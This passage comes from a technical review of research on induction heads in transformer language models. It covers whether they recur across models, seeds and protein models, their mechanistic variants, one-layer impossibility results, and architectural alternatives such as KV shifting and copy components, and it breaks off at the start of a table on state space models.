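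These studies also leave out the most capable models. Most of the open models they cover date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the studies measures a closed frontier model. Outside researchers can't compute a prefix-matching score without a model's attention patterns, which a company's public interface doesn't normally provide.

### Proteins and speech

Protein models offer a test on quite different data. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and many proteins repeat a segment, either exactly or with a few substitutions. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied two transformers trained on protein sequences, ESM-3 and ESM-C. Both models learn by filling in hidden amino acids from the sequence on both sides, instead of predicting the next one.

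The researchers tested two protein language models, including ESM-3, by hiding one amino acid in a repeated segment. Both models filled it in correctly at least 99% of the time when the two copies were identical, and about 79% of the time when the copies differed near the hidden position. In ESM-3, 149 of the 1,152 heads consistently mattered for the inexact repeats. Of these, 99 attended to positions at a fixed distance and 43 favoured particular amino acids. The remaining seven were induction heads, which attended to the matching position in the other copy and were the first group of heads to raise the probability of the correct amino acid.

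These heads don't meet the strict definition of an induction head, because they attend to the counterpart of a hidden position rather than to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. The fixed-distance heads seem to supply context much as previous-token heads do, although much of the information also passes through the MLP layers. Still, since both the data and the training task are different, the resemblance suggests that transformers form heads for copying across repeats in more than one kind of sequence.

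The evidence from speech is weaker. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) found similar patterns of prefix-matching heads in SpiritLM whether the random tokens represented text, speech or a mixture. But SpiritLM is Llama-2-7B trained further on speech, so it may have kept the heads it started with. Its scores were generally lower than those of the original Llama. None of these studies covers transformers trained on genomes, music or images, so whether induction heads recur there remains an open question.

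### Do the heads return when training is repeated?

Training begins from random weights, set by a number called the seed. Repeating the training with a new seed tests whether a structure depends on particular starting weights. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) compared four runs of a small two-layer model, each with a different seed. Every run produced both previous-token and induction heads, with one of each in two runs and two of each in the other two.

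The induction heads had different positions within the second layer, but the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. A two-layer model also can't show whether the depth of induction heads varies.

Other small experiments also found induction heads in repeated training runs. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) repeated its main results with five seeds and found several induction heads of varying strength in each model. When the researchers ablated all but one head in a layer, stronger heads did better at the task than weaker ones. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) used three seeds for each of six training set-ups, and the heads emerged at nearly the same point each time.

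For Pythia, the evidence across seeds is about previous-token heads, the other half of the induction circuit. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) followed these heads through several training runs of four models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Attention to the previous token began earlier and peaked higher in the larger models. The study measured only attention, which it acknowledges isn't enough to establish what the heads do.

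None of this work establishes whether retraining a deep language model produces induction heads in the same layers. Researchers could test this by scoring every head in the models from *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 training runs to the Pythia collection, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. Its analysis covered performance, internal representations and weights, and found that training was largely stable, with some exceptions. Such collections are rare because they are expensive. *Pythia* (2023) estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million, and its developers trained one copy of each model instead.

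### How many independent cases are there?

There are fewer independent cases than models. Olsson and colleagues trained each of their 34 models once, and all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order. The Pythia models were also trained on the same text in the same order. In the eight-model study, DistilGPT-2 is a compressed model trained to imitate GPT-2. Saldaña Ulloa treats model family as a confounder in every comparison between models.

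Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that most studies of circuits examine a single model, often at a single point in training, and that even broad findings can depend on the random seed. There may also be publication bias, since a paper that finds induction heads is easier to write than one that looks for them and finds nothing.

A more cautious count is by developer: language models with reported induction heads come from at least seven, namely Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, EleutherAI, Mistral, Alibaba and Google. None of these studies reports an ordinary transformer of two or more layers that learned from ordinary text without forming them. The heads also formed in repeated training runs, so a lucky seed is an unlikely explanation. They are unlikely to depend on human language, because protein models have them too. The recurrence condition therefore looks well supported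 for transformers, at least for the behaviour that the prefix-matching score detects.

But induction heads could still recur because these models share an architecture and training method, or because most of the language models share web text. State space models would be a more independent comparison, since they carry a fixed-size state forward instead of attending to earlier tokens, but they have no attention heads to count.

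## Are the variants one kind of mechanism or several?

Most counts identify induction heads by where they attend, but two heads can attend to the same token through different computations. To meet the shared-structure condition, each instance should have a previous-token head that feeds an induction head in a later layer. Researchers have described many heads that differ from this pattern. Some find the same token in a different way, while others match longer phrases or copy meanings instead of exact tokens. A few attend where an induction head would but lower the probability of the token they find. Whether these are all one kind of mechanism depends on which differences matter.

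### Two routes to the same token

Olsson and colleagues reported evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 work by what they call pointer arithmetic. GPT-2 adds a positional embedding, which is a list of numbers representing a token's position in the text, to the residual stream at that position. An earlier head can therefore copy a token's position instead of the token itself. The table compares the two mechanisms on the sequence A B C A.

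| Step | Canonical circuit | Pointer arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head | At B, attends to position 1 and copies the token A | At the second A, attends to the first A and copies its position, 1 |
| Record in the stream | Position 2 holds "the previous token was A" | Position 4 holds "this token also occurred at position 1" |
| Induction head's match | Compares the current token, A, with the record at position 2 | Shifts the recorded position from 1 to 2 and looks for position 2 |
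| Output | Raises B | Raises B |

In the canonical circuit, the record is at the position the induction head needs to find, so it affects the keys (K-composition). In pointer arithmetic, the record is at the current position and affects the query (Q-composition).

A simplified positional embedding shows how one set of weights can add one to any position. Let position j have the embedding p(j) = (cos ωj, sin ωj), a point on a circle. Rotating the circle by the angle ω turns p(j) into p(j + 1), whatever j is. If the earlier head copied position m and the query matrix applies this rotation, the induction head's score for position j is

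score(j) = s · cos(ω(j − m − 1)),

where s sets the strength of the match. The score is highest at j = m + 1, the position after the earlier A. A single circle would repeat itself after 2π/ω positions, so a long text requires several circles that turn at different rates. GPT-2 learns its positional embeddings during training, so its version need not be this tidy.

The two mechanisms should behave differently when A has already occurred twice. Suppose a match scores 10.8 in a text of 1,000 tokens and everything else scores zero. In the canonical circuit, both tokens that followed A score 10.8 and together get 99% of the attention. In pointer arithmetic, the earlier head may split its attention evenly between the two copies of A. Each position then reaches the query at half strength, so the two scores fall to 5.4 and the tokens together get only 31%. The earlier head could avoid this by strongly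 preferring one copy, such as the most recent. The usual prefix-matching score cannot tell the mechanisms apart, but a test that varied the number of repetitions might still help.

Olsson and colleagues gave no measurements for pointer arithmetic, but parts of it seem to exist. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences that introduce John and Mary and end with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "John". It found two "duplicate token heads" that attend strongly to an earlier copy of the current token, even in random sequences, and hypothesised that they copy the earlier token's position. It also found two heads with the attention pattern of induction heads, and traced them to previous-token heads through K-composition. So GPT-2 small appears to contain the canonical circuit and the first half of the pointer-arithmetic one. Later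 heads in this task use the induction heads' output as a signal about position rather than as a prediction of the next token.

Pointer arithmetic may be limited to certain architectures. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained couldn't use it because they didn't add positional information to the residual stream. Llama and Pythia models don't add it directly either, since they apply positions inside the attention calculation. Where positions are available, both routes use fairly basic operations. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) lists retrieving the previous position's content and looking up a given position among its standard constructions for attention layers.

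### Matching more than one token

An ordinary induction head matches only the current token. If a text contains "flew to New York" and "lives in New Zealand", matching "New" alone does not determine which name should follow "returned to New". A head that also matched the word before "New" would favour "York".

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (*In-Context Language Learning*, 2024) found heads that match two tokens and called them n-gram heads, where an n-gram is a run of n tokens. They trained an eight-layer transformer, with one head per layer, on strings from randomly generated finite automata, which are simple machines that emit a symbol each time they move from one state to another. Each problem came from a different automaton, so the model had to learn the pattern from the context.

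The heads in layers 2 and 3 both attend to the previous token. By the time the layer 3 head copies from a position, that position already holds a record of its own predecessor. Each position can therefore end up with a record of the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 attends to tokens that followed an earlier copy of the last two tokens, so in A B C … A B it attends to C. More generally, a head that matches n tokens attends from position i to an earlier position j when

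xᵢ₋ₖ₊₁ = xⱼ₋ₖ for every k from 1 to n,

where x is the token at each position. With n = 1, this is the rule for an ordinary induction head.

Akyürek and colleagues inferred this mechanism from attention patterns, which they acknowledged cannot show what the heads compute. Their comparisons of models' predictions give some independent support. On a distance scale from 0 (identical predictions) to 1 (no overlap), a 12-layer transformer was on average 0.21 from a model that predicts from the last two tokens, but 0.36 from the true probabilities. A two-layer transformer was closer to a model that uses only the last token (0.20) than to one that uses two (0.25).

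D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, showed that exact and partial matching can be settings of a single circuit. In their construction, several heads in the first layer copy tokens from fixed distances back, and one head in the second layer compares these records with the current context. For two-token contexts, its score for a candidate position is

score = β₁ · [last token matches] + β₂ · [token before it matches],

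where each bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The attention is proportional to e^score. If β₂ is zero, the head ignores the older token and is an ordinary induction head. If both weights are large, it attends almost entirely to two-token matches, as an n-gram head does.

Between these extremes, the head combines both kinds of evidence. Suppose a context has one position where both tokens match, five where only one does, and 44 where neither does. With equal weights, the attention divides as follows.

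| β₁ = β₂ | Full match | Five partial matches | 44 non-matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 21% | 68% |
| 3 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 0.2% |

Relying on partial matches makes sense when full matches are rare and shorter contexts are informative. D'Angelo and colleagues tested this on Markov chains with five symbols, in which each symbol depends only on the previous two. When contexts that ended in the same symbol tended to have similar continuations, the trained models gave more weight to matching the latest symbol than to matching the one before it. A version of the construction in which only β₁ and β₂ were trained predicted as well as the fully trained transformers. A standard transformer with an MLP layer also learned the same two-stage circuit.

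The results suggest that n-gram heads and ordinary induction heads use one algorithm with different weights, at least in these simple settings. (*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) uses the name "statistical induction heads" for heads that learn Markov chains from context.) Scherlis's two-layer models also support this, because their induction heads matched both one-token and two-token prefixes. But the wiring varies. Akyürek and colleagues found previous-token heads working in sequence, in a model whose single head per layer ruled out a parallel arrangement, while D'Angelo and colleagues found heads working in parallel.

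### Matching and copying by meaning

Some heads that pass the behavioural test for induction also do something less literal than copying. Olsson and colleagues found this in two of the three heads they examined closely in their largest model.

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

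In a text that gives the same passage in English, French and German, the translation head attends to the word in the earlier version that corresponds to the next word. Its attention moves back and forth where word order differs. It does not always raise the right word's logit directly, and Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers process its output further. That would fit its low copying score of 0.20. The score is 2f − 1, where f is the share of the total logit increase that goes to the attended token. That share is only 60% for the translation head, compared with about 95% for the literal copying head.

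To test the pattern-matching head, the researchers wrote lines of two words drawn from categories such as months, colours, animals and fruit. Each line ended in a number labelling its combination of categories. After "January bird", the head attended mostly to the label for "April fish", which is also a month followed by an animal, rather than the label for "grey bird", which shares a word with it. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention went to correct positions. With four combinations, spreading attention evenly over earlier labels would put about a quarter there.

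The canonical circuit could do this without a new algorithm. If earlier layers have already given "sea" and "mer" similar representations, its usual comparison would match them. Olsson and colleagues suggested that literal copying may be a special case of this looser matching, or that a head copies literally when it reads the tokens directly and more abstractly when it reads what earlier layers have computed. They could not work out how these heads are wired. Because they chose the heads as examples, their results show that one head can do both literal copying and looser matching, but not how common such heads are.

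*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* found that larger models mostly use different heads to copy single tokens and to copy whole words. These tasks differ because many words consist of several tokens. "Waxwing", for example, might be split into "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies one token at a time would have to copy each piece in turn, while a head that copies whole words could transfer all three at once.

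To find heads of the second sort, the researchers showed a model a list of random tokens followed by a word, and then repeated the list. They recorded one head's output just before the word should reappear, and inserted it into another run where the first half of the prompt contained unrelated tokens. They measured how much this raised the probability of the word's *second* token, "ax". If the head raised this probability before the model had reached the first token, "w", it was probably carrying the whole word. For comparison, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the next token alone.

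The heads that scored highest for copying tokens hardly overlapped with those that scored highest for copying words, and the two scores were uncorrelated. Heads that copy tokens attend to the next token, as standard induction heads do, but heads that copy words tend to attend to the *last* token of the next word. The researchers call these concept induction heads. Some heads are harder to classify. In Llama-2-7B, the head with the third-highest token-copying score also attends strongly to the ends of words.

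Ablation gives the clearest evidence that the two groups do different jobs. In Llama-2-7B, ablating the concept heads made the model less accurate at translating words and giving synonyms and antonyms, but did not affect literal copying. Ablating the token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense, but had little effect on the other tasks. The model could still copy lists of English words after either ablation, so each group can apparently do that task alone. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results, but the effects of ablating token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

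With 32 token heads ablated, models began to paraphrase text they had been asked to copy. Llama-2-7B dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" from a sentence and changed "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as a list comprehension, a more compact way to write the same operation. The models seem to have kept the meaning of the text after losing much of their access to its exact tokens.

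Another experiment supports the view that concept heads carry meanings. The researchers took the output of these heads while Llama-2-7B was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted it while the model was translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese word for "child". This worked best when they inserted the output of about 80 heads.

Concept heads are less clearly induction heads in the ordinary sense. Most don't do well on the prefix-matching test because they attend to the wrong token, and the test's random tokens contain no words for them to copy. But they may share an origin with token heads. Some of the strongest concept heads in OLMo-2-7B copied single tokens early in training and words later, though the pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

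*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* also discusses two other proposed types. Ren and colleagues (2024) studied "semantic induction heads", which encode grammatical and semantic relations between words. These relations can hold between words that are new to the text, so it seems a stretch to call this induction unless the head also uses an earlier example. Yang and colleagues (2025) described "symbolic induction heads", which continue a pattern of abstract variables. After "cat dog cat, red blue red, oak elm", for instance, the next word should match the first in its group. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* identifies these with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that the prompt demonstrates. Symbolic induction heads may follow the induction rule, but they apply it to something quite different from tokens.

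### Heads that lower the probability of a repeat

Heads that attend to the right token but have negative copying scores are now usually called anti-induction heads. They can't be distinguished from induction heads by attention alone, and a natural hypothesis is that they have the same circuit with the sign of the output reversed.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) gives a different explanation, based on head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" just because it has already appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the right answer, "war", more likely.

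The weights fit this account closely. For 85% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues gave the head a query representing a prediction of one token, that token's key scored highest for 96% of the vocabulary. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and what remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

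Copy suppression could explain anti-induction. When A recurs in a repeated random sequence, an induction head predicts B, the token that followed A earlier. A suppression head would detect that prediction, attend to the earlier B and reduce the prediction of B. It would get a high prefix-matching score without comparing the current A with the earlier one. Across several models, heads that suppressed copying more strongly on a task with names also tended to show more anti-induction on random tokens. The head in layer 10 ranked first on both among GPT-2 small's heads. This correlation doesn't rule out that other anti-induction heads use a reversed induction circuit. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia, but did not establish the mechanism there.

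Suppression heads can make ablation results misleading. If researchers ablate an induction head, it no longer predicts B, so a suppression head has less to suppress. The two changes partly cancel out, and the induction head looks less important than it is. When McDougall and colleagues ablated three heads that copy names in GPT-2 small, two suppression heads accounted for 39% of the model's compensation on the task with names. Something similar may have contributed to the weak ablation effects that Saldaña Ulloa found in GPT-2 models, although nobody has tested this directly.

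### Behaviour, algorithm or wiring?

Two heads can have the same mechanism in at least three senses: they might behave alike on a chosen test, follow the same steps, or consist of the same parts connected in the same way. Pointer arithmetic and the canonical circuit behave alike but are wired differently. Whether they follow the same steps depends on how detailed the description is. Both "find an earlier copy of the current token and copy what came next", but the canonical circuit stores a token and pointer arithmetic stores a position.

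Research on modular addition shows how much this choice matters. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so that 7 + 8 = 3 on a 12-hour clock. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe two circuits that small networks learn for it. Both place the numbers a and b on a circle. The "clock" circuit adds their angles, so the result points directly to the answer. The "pizza" circuit takes the average of the two points:

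½(cos x + cos y, sin x + sin y) = cos((x − y)/2) · (cos((x + y)/2), sin((x + y)/2)),

where x and y are the angles of a and b. The average depends on the difference between the angles as well as their sum. For 1 and 7, which are opposite each other on a 12-hour clock, it falls at the centre and gives no information about the answer, while the clock circuit still points to 8. The pizza circuit has to make up for this elsewhere, for instance by using other circles. Both circuits can even occur in the same network.

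Researchers had also proposed a single algorithm for modular addition and for combining permutations (reorderings of a list). It represented each number or permutation as a mathematical operation and then composed the operations. But Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on permutations under the same conditions. They found a different mechanism, based on sorting the permutations into sets called cosets, so the claim of a common algorithm failed at that level of description.

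McCracken and colleagues then proposed a common mechanism at a more abstract level. A number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 can only be 10, because each remainder leaves a set of candidates and only one number is in both sets. They argue that networks solve modular addition in roughly this way, with neurons that respond to approximate sets of candidates, and that clock and pizza circuits are two ways of implementing it. Their theory also implies that a network needs only a few frequencies (a frequency is how many times the pattern goes round the circle), and that the number needed grows with the logarithm of n, the size of the clock. They confirmed this trend in several architectures.

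A description of a mechanism should predict what happens when we change the input or remove a component, because a vague enough description will fit any two circuits that give the same answers. "Use the context to predict the next token" covers every head in this section but makes no such prediction. "Find an earlier match and copy what followed" is more useful because it predicts success on random repeated tokens and excludes copy suppression, which requires only that some other component has predicted a repeat. It doesn't predict which earlier head matters, so it doesn't distinguish pointer arithmetic from the canonical circuit.

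Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require researchers to describe the algorithm at all. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To approximate this, they take a model and alter components outside the circuit for the task, which gives a variant that should still use the same algorithm. They then check whether the variant's internal representations are closer to those of the original model or to those of a second model. They repeat this n times in each direction and compute

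congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|,

where s is the number of comparisons, out of 2n, in which the variant is at least as close to its own original. If the variants are equally likely to be closer to either model, s/n is about 1 and congruity is about 1. If they are always closer to their own original, congruity is 0. At 80%, it is 0.4.

The test worked well on models whose programs Sun and Toneva already knew. They wrote six programs to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 transformers for each. Models with the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different programs that worked by sorting, but only 0.01 between those programs and ones that worked by counting. On the task with names, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier evidence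 that the two families use different circuits for that task.

Sun and Toneva's method would be a reasonable way to compare induction heads, though they did not use it for this. Researchers would still have to choose the criterion for counting variants as one mechanism. They first have to decide which components belong to the circuit, and Sun and Toneva define equivalence relative to a chosen level of abstraction. A result such as 0.43 also does not settle whether two ways of sorting are one mechanism or two.

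### How many instances are there?

The table applies the three criteria to the main types.

| Type of head | Copies repeated random tokens? | Copies what followed an earlier match? | Uses a record of previous tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary induction head in small models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pointer-arithmetic head | Yes | Yes | No |
| n-gram head | Probably, once enough tokens match | Yes | Yes, from several heads |
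| Translation or pattern-matching head | Yes | Yes, if matches can be approximate | Unknown |
| Concept head | Weakly, if at all | Probably, for whole words | Unknown |
| Copy-suppression head | No, makes them less likely | No | No |

The behavioural criterion gives a large count because it includes any head in any model that passes both tests on random tokens, but it leaves out most concept heads. Counting by algorithm and allowing approximate matches would probably include them. In Llama-2-7B, the researchers needed 32 token heads to produce paraphrasing and about 80 concept heads to transfer meanings most effectively. These numbers were convenient for experiments and are not full counts, but they suggest that including concept heads could more than triple the total, from about 3% of the model's 1,024 heads to about 11%.

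Counting by wiring gives a much smaller number, because researchers have confirmed the canonical circuit in detail mainly in two-layer models. The evidence in GPT-2 small is weaker, and nobody has identified what supplies the keys for most heads in larger models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes redundancy in the connections between previous-token heads and induction heads, so even the canonical wiring need not consist of one-to-one pairs. It seems sensible to include circuits with extra previous-token heads, just as a biologist would still recognise a feed-forward loop if a gene had an additional regulator. Pointer arithmetic is harder to include, because the earlier head does a different job.

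The shared-structure condition for a motif holds in small models but remains unproven in large ones. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that literal induction heads share an algorithm. To find out whether large models share the wiring too, researchers could ablate previous-token heads and duplicate-token heads, recompute the attention patterns each time, and compare the effects.

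## Does copying from context require this structure?

Networks can copy from context without pairing a previous-token head with an induction head. A theorem about ordinary transformers implies that a small model needs at least two layers to copy reliably, but slight changes to the architecture allow a single layer to do it, and some models copy well without any attention heads. The need to copy therefore explains less about why the pair keeps forming than the theorem might suggest.

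### A limit on one-layer transformers

The theorem comes from Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. In their version of the task, a model reads n tokens. At each position, it has to output the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token, or a blank if there is no earlier copy. They measure a model's size by multiplying its number of heads h, its width m (the length of the list of numbers at each position) and the number of bits p in each number it computes. A one-layer transformer that solves the task on every sequence of length n must satisfy

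h · m · p ≥ (n − 1) / 2C,

where C is a constant that does not depend on n. If the text is twice as long, the minimum size roughly doubles.

A two-layer transformer can be far smaller. The number of heads and the width can stay fixed as the text length n grows, and only the precision has to increase, in proportion to log n (as long as the vocabulary is no larger than n). Going from a thousand tokens to a million multiplies the one-layer minimum by 1,000 but only doubles the precision that two layers need.

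The proof uses communication complexity, which *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) describes as measuring how many bits separate parties must exchange to compute something when each holds a different part of the input. Here, Alice holds a list of k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice doesn't know which one, and she can send him only one message. She has to send at least k bits, because with fewer, some two different lists would produce the same message, and Bob would get a wrong answer for one of them wherever they differ.

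Alice and Bob can turn this problem into an induction task by writing a sequence together. Bob writes a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others. Alice fills in her bits, and the sequence ends with another question mark. If her bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third, they write the following, with Alice's tokens in bold:

> 0 **1** 0 **0** ? **1** 0 **1** ?

A model that solves the induction task finds the earlier question mark and outputs the token after it, which is the third bit.

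In a one-layer model, Alice can do her part of the calculation without knowing which bit Bob wants. A head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all positions, and each position's contribution depends only on its token and its location. For each head, Alice sends Bob the weighted average of her tokens' values, which is m numbers, and the logarithm of their total weight. Bob adds the contributions of his own tokens and finishes the calculation. The message takes at most C · h · m · p bits. It must contain at least k bits, and k is (n − 1)/2, so the bound follows.

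This argument fails with a second layer. Before the second layer reads one of Alice's positions, the first layer may have added a record of the previous token, which Bob wrote. Alice can't calculate that record herself. When an induction head uses K-composition, a previous-token head supplies this kind of record.

Some of the theorem's assumptions favor the one-layer model. Its queries, keys and values can be any function of a token and its position, and the final step can turn a position's numbers into an output in any way, so adding an MLP layer would not help. But Sanford and colleagues also require the model to be right on every possible sequence, while a language model only has to copy correctly often enough to lower its loss. They point out that a related bound in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, on combining two functions, applies to average cases too. Yang and colleagues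 note that similar arguments show small one-layer transformers cannot check whether brackets are correctly nested, so the limit is not specific to copying.

The bound is also weak for models of ordinary size. A layer with 12 heads, a width of 768 and 16-bit numbers has a size, h · m · p, of about 147,000. Alice rounds each number she sends to 3p bits, so C is at least 3. For a text of 8,192 tokens, the theorem's lower bound on size is then at most about 1,400, so it does not rule out a one-layer model of this size that copies perfectly at this length.

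Trained one-layer transformers nevertheless fail on much shorter sequences. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, tested models on associative recall, in which a model reads key-value pairs and then has to give the value for a key. (These keys are tokens in the text, not the keys an attention head computes.) A one-layer transformer was right only 2% of the time. Widening it to as many as 2,048 dimensions didn't help, even though the sequences had only 256 tokens. At that width, a single head with 16-bit numbers has a size of about 33,000, so the bound can't explain the failure.

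A more likely reason is that a real head has fewer options than the theorem allows, and nothing it can read at [B] in the first layer refers to [A]. A very wide layer might overcome this by packing a summary of the whole text into one position and decoding it afterwards, but training apparently doesn't find that solution.

The theorem also sets only a minimum depth, which pointer arithmetic and the canonical circuit both meet with two layers. Longer matches may require more layers. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) shows that, under an additional assumption, an attention-only transformer with two layers and one head per layer cannot represent an induction head that matches four or more tokens.

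### What if the keys already contain the previous token?

One way to find out whether copying really needs two layers is to build part of the circuit into the architecture. Olsson and colleagues did this with what they called smeared keys. They replaced the key at each position with a mixture of its own key and that of the position before it:

new kⱼ = σ(a) · kⱼ + (1 − σ(a)) · kⱼ₋₁

Here a is a number that each head learns, and the function σ turns it into a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is close to 0, the key at "Okonjo" is almost entirely the key of "Professor". A head at the second "Professor" can then find "Okonjo" directly, and it copies "Okonjo" because the values are not smeared.

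The fraction has to be fairly small for this to work well. Suppose a full match scores 10, no match scores 0, and the text is A B C A. If the fraction is 0.1, B scores 9 and each A scores 1, so B gets more than 99% of the attention. If it is 0.5, B and both copies of A all score 5, so B gets only about a third of the attention.

One-layer models with smeared keys showed the improvement in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and deeper models with smeared keys showed it earlier in training. An induction head therefore needs keys that reflect the preceding token, but those keys don't have to come from a previous-token head.

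KV shifting attention extends the idea to values. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, from the Chinese AI company Baichuan, give each head four extra numbers to learn:

new K = α₁ · K + α₂ · Shift(K)
new V = β₁ · V + β₂ · Shift(V)

Shift moves every key or value one position later, so position j receives what belonged to position j − 1. If α₂ and β₁ are 1 and the other two are 0, a head matches the previous token's key and copies the current token's value, as in induction. With the opposite setting, a head finds an earlier occurrence of a token and copies what came before it.

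Xu and colleagues proved that one such layer with a single head can represent an idealised induction head exactly. The two-layer construction they compare it with needs streams twice as wide and only approximates the induction head. They acknowledge that they haven't ruled out a better two-layer construction.

In a test with random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, a one-layer standard transformer struggled to learn induction, while a two-layer one learned it perfectly. One layer with KV shifting also learned it perfectly, and much faster, with half as many parameters as the two-layer model. Adding two more layers to the standard model did not speed it up. When Xu and colleagues reduced the width to eight numbers, the standard two-layer model did very poorly. That makes sense if a standard transformer has to keep a token and a record of its predecessor in the same stream. KV shifting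 gave no advantage in memorising about 200 fixed three-token sequences, so the benefit seems fairly specific to using the context.

KV shifting also seems to help full language models modestly. The average score on eight benchmarks rose from 36.5 to 38.6 in a model with 2.9 billion parameters and from 38.1 to 38.8 in one with 19 billion. Xu and colleagues trained each of these models only once, on private data, but they also trained a smaller model in five pairs of runs with different seeds, and its training loss was lower with KV shifting in every pair.

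The settings the heads learned are perhaps more informative. The 2.9-billion-parameter model has 128 sets of keys and values. The table sorts them by whether the current or the previous token has the larger coefficient.

| Key mainly from | Value mainly from | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | Current token | 50 |
| Previous token | Previous token | 52 |
| Previous token | Current token (induction) | 17 |
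| Current token | Previous token | 9 |

The coefficients start at random, so each row should begin with about 32. Every head in this model could do induction without help from an earlier layer, yet training reduced the number with the right setting to about half the number expected by chance. Most heads apparently serve other functions. This count is only a rough guide to the number of induction heads, because some coefficients became negative and Xu and colleagues didn't report prefix-matching scores for these heads.

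### Taking over the job of copying

Smeared keys and KV shifting change how a head copies. Another experiment would be to have a different component do the copying and see whether induction heads still form. *Copy-Paste Language Models* comes close to this, although its main aim was to build better language models. About 60% of the tokens in its training text had already appeared in the preceding context of up to 4,000 tokens, so a component that copies well could often help with prediction.

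The extra component sits at the end of the network, next to the ordinary output layer. It compares the final stream at the current position with the final streams at earlier positions and divides its attention among them. The probability it gives to a token is the total attention on the positions that hold that token. The model then mixes the two predictions:

p(token) = (1 − λ) · p_output(token) + λ · p_copy(token)

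The model computes a new λ at each step. Suppose the ordinary output layer gives "Okonjo" a probability of 0.001 and the copying component gives it 0.8. If λ is 0.6, the final probability is about 0.48.

The copying component seems to replace induction heads. Models with it had only 4, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and one strong head usually did most of the induction. The component's advantage at copying was clearest in long sequences. In sequences of 2,048 tokens, an ordinary model with full attention had a loss of 13.8 on the repeated half, worse than the 10.8 it would get by giving every token the same probability. Full-attention models with the component predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length.

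This is some of the best evidence that induction heads depend on the need to copy, because fewer formed when another component did the copying. The few that remain are not surprising, because the copying component has to find the right earlier position from the final streams. For it to copy "Okonjo" after the second "Professor", either the stream at "Okonjo" must contain something about "Professor", or the stream at the second "Professor" must already contain a prediction of "Okonjo". In both cases, earlier layers have to connect the two tokens, so the component takes over the last step of induction more easily than the first.

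The lower count may have another explanation, because the copying component also changes how the rest of the network learns. In an ordinary model, all the training signal passes back through the output layer, which discards over 99% of it by one measure. The copying component provides a second route that loses much less of it. Blocking the signal along this route removed most of the improvement in performance. The component also gave no improvement in models that read text as bytes, where the vocabulary is so small that the output layer isn't a bottleneck. Counting induction heads in the model with the blocked route would help show whether they are rarer because they are less useful or because the network learns differently.

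### Recall in state space models

State space models, which carry a fixed-size state forward instead of attending to earlier tokens, provide a more distant comparison. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, studied how several such models, including one called Mamba, solve associative recall. A typical sequence looks like this:

> A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C → 3

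Each sequence contained 32 key-value pairs, drawn from a combined vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values, and each small model trained on about 100,000 sequences. The pairing was random, so a model could not memorise the answers.

To find out where a model links a key to its value, they used interchange interventions. They first replaced the relevant key with a different token, such as changing the first C above to an F, which usually made the model fail. Then they copied the first layer's output at one position in the original sequence to the same position in the corrupted one, and checked whether this restored the right answer.

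If inserting them at the value (the 3) restores the answer, the first layer must have copied information about the key to that position, as a previous-token head does. The second layer can then use that information to find the value. If only inserting them at the final query (the last C) restores the answer, the first layer has retrieved it by itself. The table gives the average probability of the right value for each architecture at its best width.

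| Architecture | Original sequence | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
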